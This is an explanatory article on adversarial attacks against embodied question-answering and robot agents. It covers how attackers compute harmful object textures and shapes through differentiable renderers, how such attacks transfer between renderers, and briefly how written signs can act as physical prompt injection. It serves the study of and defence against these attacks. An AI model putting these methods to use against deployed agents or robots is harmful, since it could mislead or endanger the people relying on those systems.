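# Adversarial attacks on embodied question-answering agents in 3D environments

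## The task, the agents and the attacker

In embodied question answering (EQA), an agent must move through a 3D environment to gather the information it needs to answer a question. The environment is usually a simulated house and sometimes a real building. The agent is a program that steers a camera, on a virtual body or a robot, and turns what the camera records into an answer. Das, Datta and colleagues (2017) introduced the task in *Embodied Question Answering*, along with a dataset and a trained agent, and later work has largely kept their set-up.

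An adversarial attack on such an agent is a deliberate change to its surroundings, meant to make it err. The change may be a new pattern on a sofa, a printed patch on a wall, a beam of light or a written sign. The agent may then stop too early, miss an object or answer wrongly. Few studies test such attacks directly. In *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) identified the few views along an agent's route that most influenced its decision and altered the objects visible in them. Theirs is still the only study to attack question answering in that way. Most other evidence comes from related tasks, mainly navigation without questions and question answering about pictures.

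### One episode

The simulator puts the agent at a random spot in an unfamiliar house, say in a hallway, and gives it a question such as "What room is the chessboard located in?" The agent has no map or list of what the house contains, only the view from a single colour camera. It turns or moves forward, receives a new view, and repeats this until it selects the action "stop". Then it must answer, here with "living room".

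The agent's trajectory is the sequence of positions and camera views it passes through, as determined by its own actions. In ordinary visual question answering, the image is supplied. Here, if the agent takes a wrong turn in the hallway, the chessboard may never come into view, and even a faultless answering module would lack the visual information it needs.

The answer may also depend on objects that the question does not name. Liu and colleagues point out that in the chessboard example, the agent relies on contextual objects such as a sofa and a laptop, which suggest a living room. An attacker could therefore try to cause a wrong answer by altering the sofa rather than the chessboard.

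### PACMAN, the 2018 agent

Das and colleagues' agent, presented at a conference in 2018, became the standard target for attacks on EQA. Later papers call it PACMAN, which *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019) spells out as Planner-Controller Navigation Module. The first version of the original paper named the navigation part after Adaptive Computation Time, a technique that lets a recurrent network learn how many steps to run before it outputs a result. The survey *Deep Learning for Embodied Vision Navigation* (2021) links the two names.

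Each camera frame is 224 by 224 pixels. A convolutional neural network, which passes small learned filters over the image, turns the frame into a fixed-length list of numbers. Das and colleagues first trained this encoder on 100,000 rendered images to redraw each image, label every pixel with an object class, and estimate every pixel's depth, all at the same time. Two other networks encode the question, one for navigation and one for answering, because the two tasks depend on different words. In "What color is the chair in the kitchen?", the agent needs "kitchen" to find its way and "color" to answer.

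Navigation has two levels. The planner is a recurrent network with a running internal state $h_t$. At planner step $t$ it takes in its previous state, the encoded frame $I_t^0$, the encoded question $Q$ and its last action, and it outputs a new action and a new state:

$$a_t, h_t \leftarrow \mathrm{PLNR}(h_{t-1}, I_t^0, Q, a_{t-1})$$

The planner chooses whether to move forward, turn left, turn right or stop. After each movement, a smaller network called the controller compares the new frame with the planner's state and outputs 1 to repeat the action or 0 to return control to the planner. After five controller steps, control returns to the planner regardless of the controller's output. A forward step covers at most 0.25 metres and a turn covers 9 degrees, so crossing a room takes many steps but fewer planner decisions.

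"Stop" is an ordinary planner action, like "forward", and no separate component checks whether the chessboard is in view. If an attacker changes the scene so that "stop" becomes the most likely action at even one planner step, the search ends there.

Once the agent stops or reaches a fixed limit on actions, the answering module predicts an answer using only the last five frames. It scores each frame by how well the frame's encoding matches the encoded question, averages the five using those scores as weights, combines the result with the question, and assigns a probability to each of 172 possible answers. Given the step sizes, five consecutive frames span at most a metre of walking or 36 degrees of turning. An attack on the answer therefore has to work mainly where the agent stops, while an attack on the route has to work wherever the altered object first affects a planner decision.

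Das and colleagues trained the agent in two stages. In the first, the navigator learned to imitate shortest paths to the target, and the answering module learned from frames along those paths. In the second, they froze the answering module and tuned the navigator by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 5 for a correct answer after a voluntary stop and a small reward for each forward move that brought the agent closer. The imitation-trained agent stopped voluntarily in every test episode, whereas the tuned agent did so in only 24 to 32 per cent of them and often walked past the target.

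### The EQA-v1 dataset

The houses in EQA-v1 come from House3D, a simulator that lets an agent move through human-designed interiors. Das and colleagues kept only houses of plausible size and layout, each with at least a kitchen, a living room, a dining room and a bedroom. To generate the questions, a short program lists the objects in a house, keeps those that occur exactly once, and inserts their names into templates. The four templates cover which room an object is in, what colour it is, what colour it is in a named room, and what is on, above, below or next to it.

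They also removed questions whose answers were too predictable. Refrigerators are nearly always in kitchens, so asking where the refrigerator is tests memorised patterns more than perception. They dropped any question whose answers, across all houses, had a normalised entropy below 0.5, where 0 means the answer is always the same and 1 means all answers are equally common. This filter limits how well a blind baseline, a model that answers from the question alone, can do, but it does not make guessing useless.

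The version that Liu and colleagues attacked has 648 environments with 7,190 questions for training, 68 with 862 for validation and 58 with 933 for testing. (The first version of the 2017 paper lists slightly fewer houses and far fewer questions.) No house appears in more than one set, so the agent is always tested in houses that are new to it.

The task's definition gives the agent a random start, but *Shifting the Baseline* (2018) explains that in evaluation the agent starts a fixed number of actions away from the object. The three settings are 10, 30 and 50 actions, labelled $T_{-10}$, $T_{-30}$ and $T_{-50}$. Many of these actions are turns, so the distances are short. The mean starting distances, calculated from Liu and colleagues' undisturbed runs, are about 1.15, 2.88 and 5.68 metres. *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* lists the tuned PACMAN's answer accuracy as 50.21, 42.26 and 40.76 per cent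 in the three settings.

### Agents built on vision-language models

Most agents of 2025 and 2026 instead leave the main decisions to a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, and surround it with software for mapping and movement. *EviSeek* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents in terms that cover both old and new designs. Up to step $t$, the agent has accumulated a history $H_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ of observations and actions. It uses the question and a memory $M_t = \mathcal{R}_t(H_t)$, rather than the full history, to select either another action in the environment or a final answer, which ends the episode. The memory may be a selection, a summary or a map. PACMAN also fits this description, with the planner's internal state and the last five frames as its memory. Within this scheme, newer agents differ from older ones mostly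 in the size and lifetime of $M_t$.

*Hierarchical Floorplan-Guided Vision-Language Exploration for Embodied Question Answering* (Gassol Puigjaner and Alexis, 2026) describes HFLEX-EQA, an agent that builds a scene graph from a depth camera and an object detector as the robot moves. The graph records rooms, objects, walkable space and frontiers (the boundaries between explored and unexplored space), along with a set of key views for each room. Before each decision, the agent retrieves at most three views per room, choosing those closest to the question according to CLIP, a model that maps pictures and text into a common space.

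The vision-language model then receives the question, the graph, the retrieved views, the record of earlier decisions and a rough floorplan. It returns four things:

- a mode of exploration: search a known room, go back to an object for a better view, or look for a type of room not yet found
- a target for that mode
- an answer, if it has one
- a confidence between 0 and 1

Conventional path planning carries out the movement. When the confidence reaches 0.8, the episode ends with that answer.

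An altered object can cause errors at several points in such a system. The detector may mislabel it, the retrieval step may miss the relevant view, or the vision-language model may misread the image. A wrong label can also stay in the graph after the object has left the camera's view, so the error can last longer than it could in PACMAN's five frames.

Other designs give the agent a more elaborate memory. In *SuperNav-1.5* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent annotates a floor map with named places, descriptions and factual records, and it can keep the map for later visits. A false description from one visit could thus affect an answer on another, although nobody has tested this by attacking that system. *ASENA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets a coding agent write programs that call tools for navigation, visual inspection, object search and place memory. In EviSeek, the model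 first lists the observations that the question requires. The agent then stores only selected pictures and action outcomes on an "evidence board" and later uses the board to answer.

Agents also differ in how they decide that they have enough evidence. HFLEX-EQA compares the model's stated confidence with a threshold. *ObsGraph* (2026) asks the model whether to stop and where to explore in separate prompts, so that the two decisions do not interfere. EviSeek answers when it has worked through its initial plan or used up its budget, and Li and colleagues note that it may close an item on the plan without keeping any evidence for it. In the first two designs, the same model interprets the images and judges the evidence, so an attack that makes it misread a scene may not lower its confidence.

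The scores below are the best that each system reached on the named test, next to the best competing system in the same comparison.

| Agent | Reported by | Test | Correct answers | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperNav-1.5 | Guo and colleagues | 150 questions in the Habitat-GS simulator | 87.33% | 81.33% |
| ASENA | Cheng and colleagues | HM-EQA | 81.2% | 76.7% |
| ASENA | Cheng and colleagues | MT-HM3D, with questions about several targets | 67.1% | 55.1% |
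| HFLEX-EQA | Gassol Puigjaner and Alexis | 108 OpenEQA episodes, multiple choice | 75.0% | 59.3% |
| HFLEX-EQA | Gassol Puigjaner and Alexis | 114 ExploreEQA episodes, multiple choice | 63.2% | 54.4% |
| EviSeek | Li and colleagues | 3,436 ESI-Bench questions, some of which require handling objects | 59.3% | 55.7% |

Scores in different rows cannot be used to rank the agents, because the tests differ in difficulty and answer format. With Gemini 3.5 Pro as its model, HFLEX-EQA scores 75.0 per cent on the OpenEQA episodes when it is given answer choices and 56.5 per cent when it is not. The software around the model affects accuracy at least as much. Guo and colleagues ran five systems with the same language model, GPT-6.1-sol, and the systems' accuracy ranged from 28.00 to 87.33 per cent. An attack that succeeds against a vision-language model on its own may therefore have a larger or smaller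 effect when that model is part of an agent. All the scores in the table come from scenes that no attacker had altered.

### From an altered image to an altered object

The basic notion of an adversarial example comes from image recognition. Let $F_\theta$ be a trained network, $I$ an image and $y$ its correct label. An adversarial example is an image $I^{adv}$ for which

$$F_\theta(I^{adv}) \neq y \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert I - I^{adv} \rVert < \epsilon$$

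The first part requires the network to be wrong, and the second requires the altered image to stay close to the original. The norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ measures the distance between the two images, and $\epsilon$, the attacker's budget, limits it. A common choice of norm is the largest change to any single pixel, which Liu and colleagues limit to 32 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The difference between the two images is called the adversarial perturbation.

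This definition assumes that the attacker can give the network a finished image. Some attacks on navigation make a similar assumption for a stream of images. Wang, Hu and Mu (2025), in *Safety of Embodied Navigation*, write the altered observation at step $t$ as $V'_{t,i} = V_{t,i} + \delta_{t,i}$, where $i$ numbers the views available at that step. The perturbation $\delta_{t,i}$ can differ for every view at every step, and an attacker who varies it this way needs access to the agent's camera feed.

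Someone who can only get at the room has much less freedom. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the image at step $t$ is $I_t = \mathcal{R}(x, c_t)$. Here $x$ is the object, $c_t$ stands for the conditions at that step, such as camera position and lighting, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the renderer, the program that draws the scene. The attacker replaces $x$ with $x^{adv}$ before the episode begins. Slightly simplified, the aim becomes

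$$F_\theta(\mathcal{R}(x^{adv}, c_t)) \neq y \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x - x^{adv} \rVert < \epsilon$$

for every step $t$ in a chosen set.

The object is now fixed while $c_t$ varies. The pattern on the sofa covers half the frame from one metre away and a few dozen pixels from across the room. From the doorway, the agent may record only the back of the sofa. Shadows change the pattern's colours, and a table may hide part of it. A pattern tuned to one view can lose its effect in the next, and the attacker cannot correct it as the agent moves. The agent also combines several frames before it answers, so one spoiled view may have little effect on the answer.

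Unlike with a static image, the conditions $c_t$ depend on the agent's earlier actions, which depend on what it saw. Once the altered sofa changes a single turn, the agent follows a route that the attacker may not have planned for. The new route can hinder the attack by leading the agent away from the altered object, or help it by keeping the agent from finding the evidence it needs.

### What the attacker knows and can change

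Studies of attacks differ most in what they assume the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the model's internals, so the attacker can calculate how a small change in the input shifts the output. In a black-box attack, which does not use the internals, the attacker may query the model and observe its outputs, or may compute the perturbation on another model and rely on transfer, which means that an attack computed for one setting still works in another.

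Attackers of embodied agents differ in their access to the model and in whether they know how the renderer draws the scene, what question the user will ask and where the agent will start. Liu and colleagues computed their perturbations on PACMAN and also tried attacks on three other agents, one with a different recurrent unit, one without memory and one with a different image encoder. They drew the altered scenes with the dataset's original renderer, whose internals their method did not use, and they changed the question and the starting point. These experiments do test transfer, but the three other agents are close relatives of PACMAN built for the same dataset, so the results provide little evidence about transfer to a vision-language agent of 2026.

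Such agents often combine white-box and black-box components. HFLEX-EQA queries its vision-language model over the internet, and if that model is commercial, the attacker cannot inspect its weights. But the detector that labels objects and the CLIP model that selects views are public, so anyone can compute gradients through them. An attacker could in principle mount a white-box attack on the agent's map and memory without access to the vision-language model's weights.

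As for what the attacker can change, Wang and colleagues divide attacks on navigation agents into physical attacks, which act through the environment, and model-based attacks, which target the model itself, for instance with poisoned training data or malicious prompts. Physical attacks are the ones that matter for an altered room. They include the following:

- **Texture.** The attacker recolours the surface of an existing object and leaves its form alone. Liu and colleagues make this their default because it seems the easiest to carry over to real objects, by printing or projection.
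- **Shape.** The attacker deforms the object itself, which is simple in a simulator and laborious in a real room.
- **Patch.** The attacker confines the change to a limited area, such as a sticker, but usually allows it to be conspicuous.
- **Placed object.** The attacker adds something new to the scene. Wang and colleagues describe work on instruction-following navigation in which the attacker optimised the look of an added 3D object to induce a desired behaviour.
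- **Light.** A projector or laser alters what the camera records without anyone touching an object.

Written signs do not fit neatly into the survey's division. Text on a wall is a physical change, but it affects a vision-language model through the model's handling of language, as an instruction or a supposed fact. This is called physical prompt injection. An attacker may be able to write such a sign by hand, without any optimisation.

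### Measures of answering and navigation

Answer accuracy is the share of questions that the agent answers correctly. PACMAN is correct when its most probable answer matches the reference answer. Recent tests use multiple choice, exact matching, or a language model that judges free-form answers.

Accuracy does not reveal whether the agent found anything. Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Answering Without Arriving*, report a vision-language agent that reached no target in 200 episodes and still answered 45.5 per cent of the questions. Studies therefore add measures of movement. Three of them date from the original EQA paper, in metres along the shortest walkable path:

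- $d_T$, the distance to the target when the agent stops. Lower is better.
- $d_\Delta$, the initial distance minus the final distance. Higher is better, and a negative value means that the agent ended farther away than it began.
- $d_{min}$, the smallest distance to the target at any point in the episode. Lower is better.

Suppose the agent starts 5 metres from the chessboard, passes within 1 metre of it, and stops 3 metres away. Then $d_T$ is 3, $d_\Delta$ is 2 and $d_{min}$ is 1. A $d_{min}$ smaller than $d_T$ means the agent came closer to the target and then moved away. PACMAN did this even without an attacker. In the ten-action setting, Das and colleagues found a $d_{min}$ of 0.24 metres and a $d_T$ of 1.67 metres for the tuned agent. They attribute its undiminished accuracy to the answering module's ability to use frames along the route, but they also describe the module as using only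 the last five frames.

An agent can be close to an object and still not have a good view of it. When Das and colleagues led the answering module along the shortest path to the object, it ranked the correct answer lower on average than several agents that found their own way. The shortest path ended at the object but did not always give the best view of it.

Navigation studies more often use success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent reaches its target, and success weighted by path length (SPL), which also rewards a direct route. Each episode receives a score of

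$$S \cdot \frac{L}{\max(P, L)}$$

and SPL is the average of these scores over all episodes. $S$ is 1 if the episode succeeds and 0 if it fails, $L$ is the length of the shortest path and $P$ the length of the path that the agent took. An agent that succeeds after walking 12 metres where 6 would have done scores 0.5 for that episode. An attack can lower SPL without lowering the success rate, simply by sending the agent on a detour.

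Papers define success differently. Garg and colleagues require the specific target object to lie within 1.5 metres and to fill at least 0.5 per cent of the image. In their single-object navigation test, Guo and colleagues require an explicit stop less than 1 metre from an approved viewpoint, and passing the target earlier does not count. Gassol Puigjaner and Alexis use "success rate" for the share of correct answers, so the phrase can refer either to finding a target or to answering correctly.

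## Computing a harmful texture from the agent's output

An attacker who wants an agent to stop answering "living room" can start from the probability that the agent assigns to that answer. The attack changes the colours of a sofa, a little at a time, in whatever direction lowers this probability. Liu and colleagues use the probability itself as the attack loss, the quantity that the optimisation reduces:

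$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = P(y \mid H)$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer and $H$ is the series of recent views on which the agent bases its answer. A sofa's texture is the picture that a renderer wraps around its surface. It can contain thousands of colour values, too many to adjust by trial and error. The attacker therefore needs the gradient, which gives, for each value, how much the probability would change if that value rose slightly.

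The image is $I_t = \mathcal{R}(x, c_t)$, where $x$ is the object and $c_t$ the viewing conditions, so the texture affects the answer in two stages. The renderer $\mathcal{R}$ turns the texture into pixels, and the agent's network turns the pixels into a probability. A white-box attacker can readily differentiate the network, since training neural networks uses the same kind of derivative, but differentiating the renderer is harder.

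### Why a game renderer blocks the gradient

House3D, the simulator behind EQA-v1, draws its scenes with a renderer built on OpenGL, a common programming interface for 3D graphics (*Building Generalizable Agents with a Realistic and Rich 3D Environment*, 2018). Such a renderer treats every surface as a mesh of triangles. It first calculates where their corners, called vertices, fall on the screen. In the next step, called rasterisation, it finds the nearest triangle that covers each pixel's centre and copies that triangle's colour to the pixel.

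*Neural 3D Mesh Renderer* (Kato, Ushiku and Harada, 2017) explains why the second step causes the problem. Suppose a pixel lies just outside the sofa's outline. Moving one of the sofa's vertices very slightly does not change the pixel's colour. Once the outline reaches the pixel's centre, the colour jumps from the wall's to the sofa's. The derivative of the pixel's colour with respect to the vertex's position is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the attacker cannot use it to work out which way to move the vertex. *GenDR* (Petersen, Goldluecke and colleagues, 2022) notes that conventional renderers are formally differentiable almost everywhere, but this does not make their gradients useful.

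For colours the obstacle is less fundamental. While the triangles stay where they are, a pixel's colour varies smoothly with the texture. But an ordinary renderer outputs only the finished image, without a record of which parts of the texture went into which pixel. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, modified an existing renderer to output the texture coordinates behind each pixel. For a fixed pose and fixed lighting, they could then write the image as

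$$I = Mx + b$$

where $x$ is the texture, $M$ holds the contribution of every texture value to every pixel, and $b$ is the background. The derivative of the image with respect to the texture is simply $M$.

A differentiable renderer does this for the whole drawing process. *Modular Primitives for High-Performance Differentiable Rendering* (Laine, Hellsten and colleagues, 2020) describes a forward pass that draws the image and a backward pass that converts the derivative of a loss with respect to each pixel into derivatives with respect to shapes, textures, lights and camera.

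Renderers handle the jumps at outlines in different ways. Kato and colleagues leave the picture unchanged and modify only the backward pass. If moving a vertex by a distance $\delta x$ would change a pixel by $\delta I$, they treat the change as spread evenly over that distance, which gives a slope of $\delta I / \delta x$. They use the slope only if the change would reduce the loss. Other renderers blur the triangles' edges in the picture itself, which gives a true gradient of a slightly inaccurate picture. Laine and colleagues object to both methods, and say that the first produces gradients that do not match the picture. Their renderer, nvdiffrast, softens outlines by antialiasing, the blending of colours along edges that graphics hardware already performs. It also aims to give surfaces hidden from the camera a gradient of zero, so in an attack, a view of the sofa's back should contribute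 nothing to the colours on its front.

An attacker can also estimate the gradient without a differentiable renderer. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017) did this with the graphics program Blender in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*. They raised and lowered one scene parameter at a time, redrew the scene and compared the network's outputs, which takes two renderings per parameter. For object recognition they had only 14 parameters, such as the position and rotation of an object. A texture of 64 by 64 cells in three colours has 12,288 values, so one complete gradient would take 24,576 renderings. Liu and colleagues avoided rendering the scene that many times by replacing the OpenGL renderer with Kato and colleagues' differentiable one while they computed the attack.

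### From the answer to one cell of the texture

A small example with invented numbers shows how the two stages combine. It considers only the brightness $u$ of a single texel, one of the coloured cells that make up a texture. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and this texel's value is 0.50. In the current view, it affects two pixels, A and B. The renderer blends neighbouring texels, so this one supplies 75 per cent of A's colour and 40 per cent of B's.

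Lighting then scales the colour. In Kato and colleagues' renderer, the scaling factor is the ambient light's strength plus the directional light's strength times the cosine of the angle between the directional light and the surface normal. With both strengths at 0.5 and a cosine of 0.6, the factor is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8$.

The chain rule multiplies the derivatives along each path from the texel to the answer and adds up the paths:

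$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial u} = \frac{\partial P}{\partial I_A}\frac{\partial I_A}{\partial u} + \frac{\partial P}{\partial I_B}\frac{\partial I_B}{\partial u}$$

| | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pixel's colour from the texel | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Lighting factor | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Change in pixel per unit of texel (renderer) | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Change in $P$ per unit of pixel (network) | +0.05 | −0.02 |
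| Product | +0.0300 | −0.0064 |

The sum is +0.0236. Brightening the texel would make "living room" more probable, so the attacker darkens it. If $u$ drops from 0.50 to 0.40, the probability falls by about 0.0024. Pixel A darkens by 0.06, which is 15 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and pixel B by 8 levels.

Darkening pixel B raises the probability a little, which hurts the attack. An attacker who can edit the image directly could darken A and brighten B, but one who can change only this texel must darken or brighten both. This coupling is the main reason attacks on objects are harder than attacks on pixels.

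Changing one texel has very little effect, but a 224 by 224 frame has 50,176 pixels, and a single backward pass computes the derivative for every texel in view. The attacker adjusts all of these texels slightly, redraws the scene and computes a new gradient, because the old one is accurate only for small changes.

### One texture for many views

Now suppose the agent sees the same texel from another position, under weaker light, and the derivative there is −0.0120. The average over the two views is +0.0058. Darkening the texel still lowers the probability on average, though it raises it in the second view. Optimising such an average is the idea of expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues introduced. In the notation used here, they look for the texture that solves

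$$\max_{x^{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\Big[\log P\big(\tilde{y} \mid \mathcal{R}(x^{adv}, c)\big) - \lambda \, d\big(\mathcal{R}(x^{adv}, c), \mathcal{R}(x, c)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}$ is the average over conditions $c$ drawn from a chosen range $C$, such as distances, rotations and lighting. The term $\tilde{y}$ is the wrong label the attacker wants, $d$ measures the visible difference between the altered and the original object, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that difference. Athalye and colleagues estimated the average from batches of 40 renderings and measured $d$ in a colour space designed to match human perception.

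They applied the method to ten 3D models with 20 randomly chosen wrong labels each, and tested every texture in 100 random poses. On average, the image classifier gave the attacker's label in 83.4 per cent of poses and the correct one in 1.1 per cent. They then 3D-printed two of the objects in colour. The classifier labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, and a baseball as an espresso in 59 of 100. Making a texture work across a wider range of conditions generally required a more visible change to the object.

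Two later methods, which Liu and colleagues used as baselines, extended such attacks beyond texture. *MeshAdv* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2018) used Kato and colleagues' renderer to alter either an object's colours or the positions of its vertices, and added a penalty that keeps neighbouring pixels or vertices from changing very differently. Almost every attempt produced the intended wrong label from a fixed camera position, but attempts succeeded less often from new positions. The table shows how often altered shapes produced the intended label from 20 positions not used in the optimisation.

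| Views used to compute the shape | Horizontal range 45–60° | 35–70° | 15–75° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 28% |
| 10 | 73% | 58% | 38% |
| 15 | 79% | 74% | 48% |

More views helped in every column, but even with 15 views, the attack failed about half the time over a range of 60 degrees. An agent walking around a sofa can easily cover a wider range.

Zeng and colleagues attacked lighting, material and surface normals, the directions in which points on a surface face. In one experiment, a model answered questions about single pictures of simple solids, with no movement. They chose 100 pictures for which the model answered every question correctly. Direct changes to the pixels made it answer wrongly in 96.33 per cent of attempts, compared with 83.67 per cent for changes to surface normals, 48.67 per cent for lighting and 8.33 per cent for material. They explain the order by how local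 each change is. A surface normal affects a tiny part of the image, much like a texel, whereas a lamp changes many pixels at once.

### The objective of the 2020 attack

Liu and colleagues combined these ideas and applied them to an agent's route. With a small change of notation to show which objects the attacker alters, their objective is

$$\min_{X^{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\Big[ P\big(y \mid S, \mathcal{R}_\delta(X^{adv}, c)\big) + \lambda \, \big\lVert \mathcal{R}_\delta(X, c) - \mathcal{R}_\delta(X^{adv}, c) \big\rVert \Big]$$

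$\mathcal{R}_\delta$ is the differentiable renderer, $X$ is the set of original objects, and $X^{adv}$ is the set of altered ones. $S$ contains the three most influential views, which determine the objects in $X$. The first term is the probability of the correct answer. The second is the visible change, with $\lambda$ set to 1. Unlike Athalye and colleagues, Liu and colleagues do not target a particular wrong answer, so any drop in the probability of the correct answer serves their purpose. The optimisation runs for at most 60 rounds.

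To estimate the average, they place five cameras one metre from each object, at horizontal angles between 0 and 180 degrees. If the spacing is even, neighbouring cameras are 45 degrees apart. This sample is sparse compared with those in the table above, although Xiao and colleagues had the harder task of producing one particular wrong label. The cameras are also all one metre away, whereas an agent in the 50-action setting starts more than five metres from its target on average. The setup therefore suits the last few frames before an answer better than the approach across the house.

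The penalty only discourages large changes, while a separate limit of 32 levels per pixel prevents them. Liu and colleagues apply this limit to the rendered image rather than to the object because physical properties have different units, a reason Zeng and colleagues also give. A shift of a vertex is a length and a change of texture is a colour, so no single threshold suits both. In the rendered image, both appear as changes to pixels, which the attacker can measure on the same scale.

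This choice means the texture itself can change by more than the limit. The lighting factor was 0.8 in the worked example, but on a dimly lit sofa with a factor of 0.5, a plain area of the texture can change by 64 levels while the pixels change by only 32. If someone switches on a lamp and the factor rises to 1, its pixels differ from the original by 64 levels. The limit therefore applies to the lighting and views used in the optimisation. The limit of 32 levels, an eighth of the full range, is also looser than the 18 that Zeng and colleagues allowed in their experiments with a differentiable renderer.

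Liu and colleagues' attack was much stronger than earlier attacks on this task. In the 30-action setting, PACMAN answered 44.19 per cent of questions correctly in unaltered scenes, 15.34 per cent under *MeshAdv*, 16.38 per cent under Zeng and colleagues' method and 4.26 per cent under Liu and colleagues' attack. All these figures come from scenes drawn by the differentiable renderer.

### Texture compared with shape

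Accuracy fell to 4.26 per cent when Liu and colleagues altered textures, but only to 27.14 per cent when they altered shapes under the same pixel limit. They attribute the difference to a known tendency of convolutional networks to recognise objects more by local texture than by overall shape.

That explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate it, because the renderer's gradients are also less reliable for shape. The derivative for a texture follows directly from how the renderer mixes colours, while the derivative for a vertex depends on the approximation that Kato and colleagues substituted for a zero gradient. A weaker result for shapes may therefore partly reflect less effective optimisation. Xiao and colleagues used the same type of renderer and succeeded almost every time with either shape or texture changes, but they attacked image classifiers from one fixed view and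 ran up to 1,000 rounds of optimisation in each of five searches.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the altered objects. They took 30 objects, altered each once in texture and once in shape, and showed each altered version to ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers had no time limit and chose among the correct category, three wrong categories that the attack favoured, and "none of the above". They identified 83.3 per cent of the texture-altered objects and 32.7 per cent of the shape-altered ones.

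Texture changes harmed the agent more than shape changes did, but shape changes made objects harder for people to name. An attacker therefore has little reason to prefer changing shape. But the study tested whether people could name an object, and a sofa can be easy to name and still look odd. The study also included no unaltered objects, so it is unclear how many of the errors on textured objects came from the attack rather than the quality of the pictures. In Xiao and colleagues' own study, people chose the right label in 99.29 per cent of trials, but they had only two labels to choose from.

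Liu and colleagues also consider texture the more practical choice for a real room. However, in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024) consider changes to a whole object costly and optimise patches with adjustable opacity instead.

### Back in the original renderer

After computing their textures, Liu and colleagues saved the altered scenes to files, loaded them into the original OpenGL renderer and ran the agents again. The attacks still worked on PACMAN and the three related agents, but less well than before. The authors offer three reasons:

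- **Compression.** The original renderer requires textures as JPG files, a format that discards some fine detail. The attack may depend on that detail.
- **Different settings.** The two renderers draw the same scene slightly differently, and adversarial patterns are sensitive to small changes in an image. In the worked example, a lighting factor of 0.5 instead of 0.8 would shrink the change in pixel A from 15 levels to about 10.
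- **Poor fit.** Gradient-based optimisation can fit a texture too closely to the images on which it ran, or not closely enough. In both cases the effect carries over badly.

Liu and colleagues did not test these reasons separately, so the contribution of each is unknown. Some loss is normal for this kind of transfer. Xiao and colleagues redrew their altered shapes in Mitsuba, a renderer that simulates light more realistically, keeping the camera and lighting unchanged. About 60 per cent of the shapes still caused a wrong label, but very few produced the label the attacker had chosen. Results improved in a few trial scenes when Xiao and colleagues first estimated the camera position and lighting from a Mitsuba image and added small random variations to both during optimisation.

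Liu and colleagues take the result as a sign that the attack could work in real rooms, because non-differentiable renderers can simulate rich lighting with heavy computation. That description fits Mitsuba better than House3D, a renderer built for speed that draws more than 600 small frames per second on one graphics card. The experiment shows that the attack transfers from one simple renderer to another, but it is much weaker evidence that the attack would work with sunlight, a real camera or printed fabric.

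### Textures computed inside a robot simulator

*Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to keep using the original simulator during the optimisation. It attacks manipulation robots, arms that pick up and move objects on a table. A vision-language-action model controls each arm, taking an image and a written instruction as input and outputting a movement. The robots do not explore buildings or answer questions, so the results are evidence from a related task.

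The simulator, MuJoCo, provides no gradient for an object's appearance. At each step, the method therefore has MuJoCo draw the whole scene and nvdiffrast draw only the object under attack. A mask $m_t$, equal to 1 where the object is visible and 0 elsewhere, combines the two:

$$O_t = m_t \odot x_t^{fg} + (1 - m_t) \odot x_t^{bg}$$

Here $x_t^{fg}$ is the object rendered by nvdiffrast, $x_t^{bg}$ is the scene rendered by MuJoCo, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The robot's model receives the combined image $O_t$. The gradient runs back from the model's output through the foreground to the texture, while the background stays constant. At every step, nvdiffrast takes the object's position, camera settings and lighting from MuJoCo so that the two parts match.

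The combined images closely matched MuJoCo's own. With unaltered objects, they raised a robot's failure rate by at most 1.2 percentage points. Matching the renderers also made the attack more effective, which supports the second of Liu and colleagues' reasons. The full method made the model OpenVLA fail in 88.1 per cent of trials, compared with 76.8 per cent without matched lighting and 65.8 per cent without matched geometry. Drawing the entire scene in nvdiffrast gave a failure rate of 84.6 per cent and took 24.8 seconds per optimisation step instead of 7.2.

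The optimisation tries to push the robot's movements as far as possible from those it would make with the unaltered object. Not every moment counts equally, since an error while the gripper closes does more harm than one while the arm is idle. To find critical frames, the method passes each image through a pretrained encoder, which outputs a list of numbers $f_t$, and computes how fast that list changes and how abruptly the speed itself changes:

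$$v_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f_{t+1} - f_{t-1} \rVert_2, \qquad \alpha_t = \lvert v_t - v_{t-1} \rvert$$

It rescales both to run from 0 to 1, takes the larger as the frame's score, and gives high-scoring frames more weight. In one sample run, the moment of grasping received a weight of 0.90, and the other four stages received between 0.20 and 0.37. The weighting helped moderately, raising the failure rate to 88.1 per cent from 82.1 per cent with equal weights. Liu and colleagues instead weight views by their influence on the agent's answer.

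Chen, Huang and colleagues also store the texture as one colour per vertex and blend the colours between vertices. This leaves fewer values to optimise and favours smooth patterns, which should be less specific to one model. The table shows average failure rates over four groups of simulated tasks when the attacker aims only to disrupt the robot.

| Model | Unaltered object | Random noise | Texture optimised on one frame | Full method |
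|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 31.1% | 69.0% | 88.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 6.5% | 63.5% | 76.0% |
| π0 | 4.6% | 10.7% | 52.6% | 71.8% |
| π0.5 | 2.8% | 7.4% | 45.4% | 69.3% |

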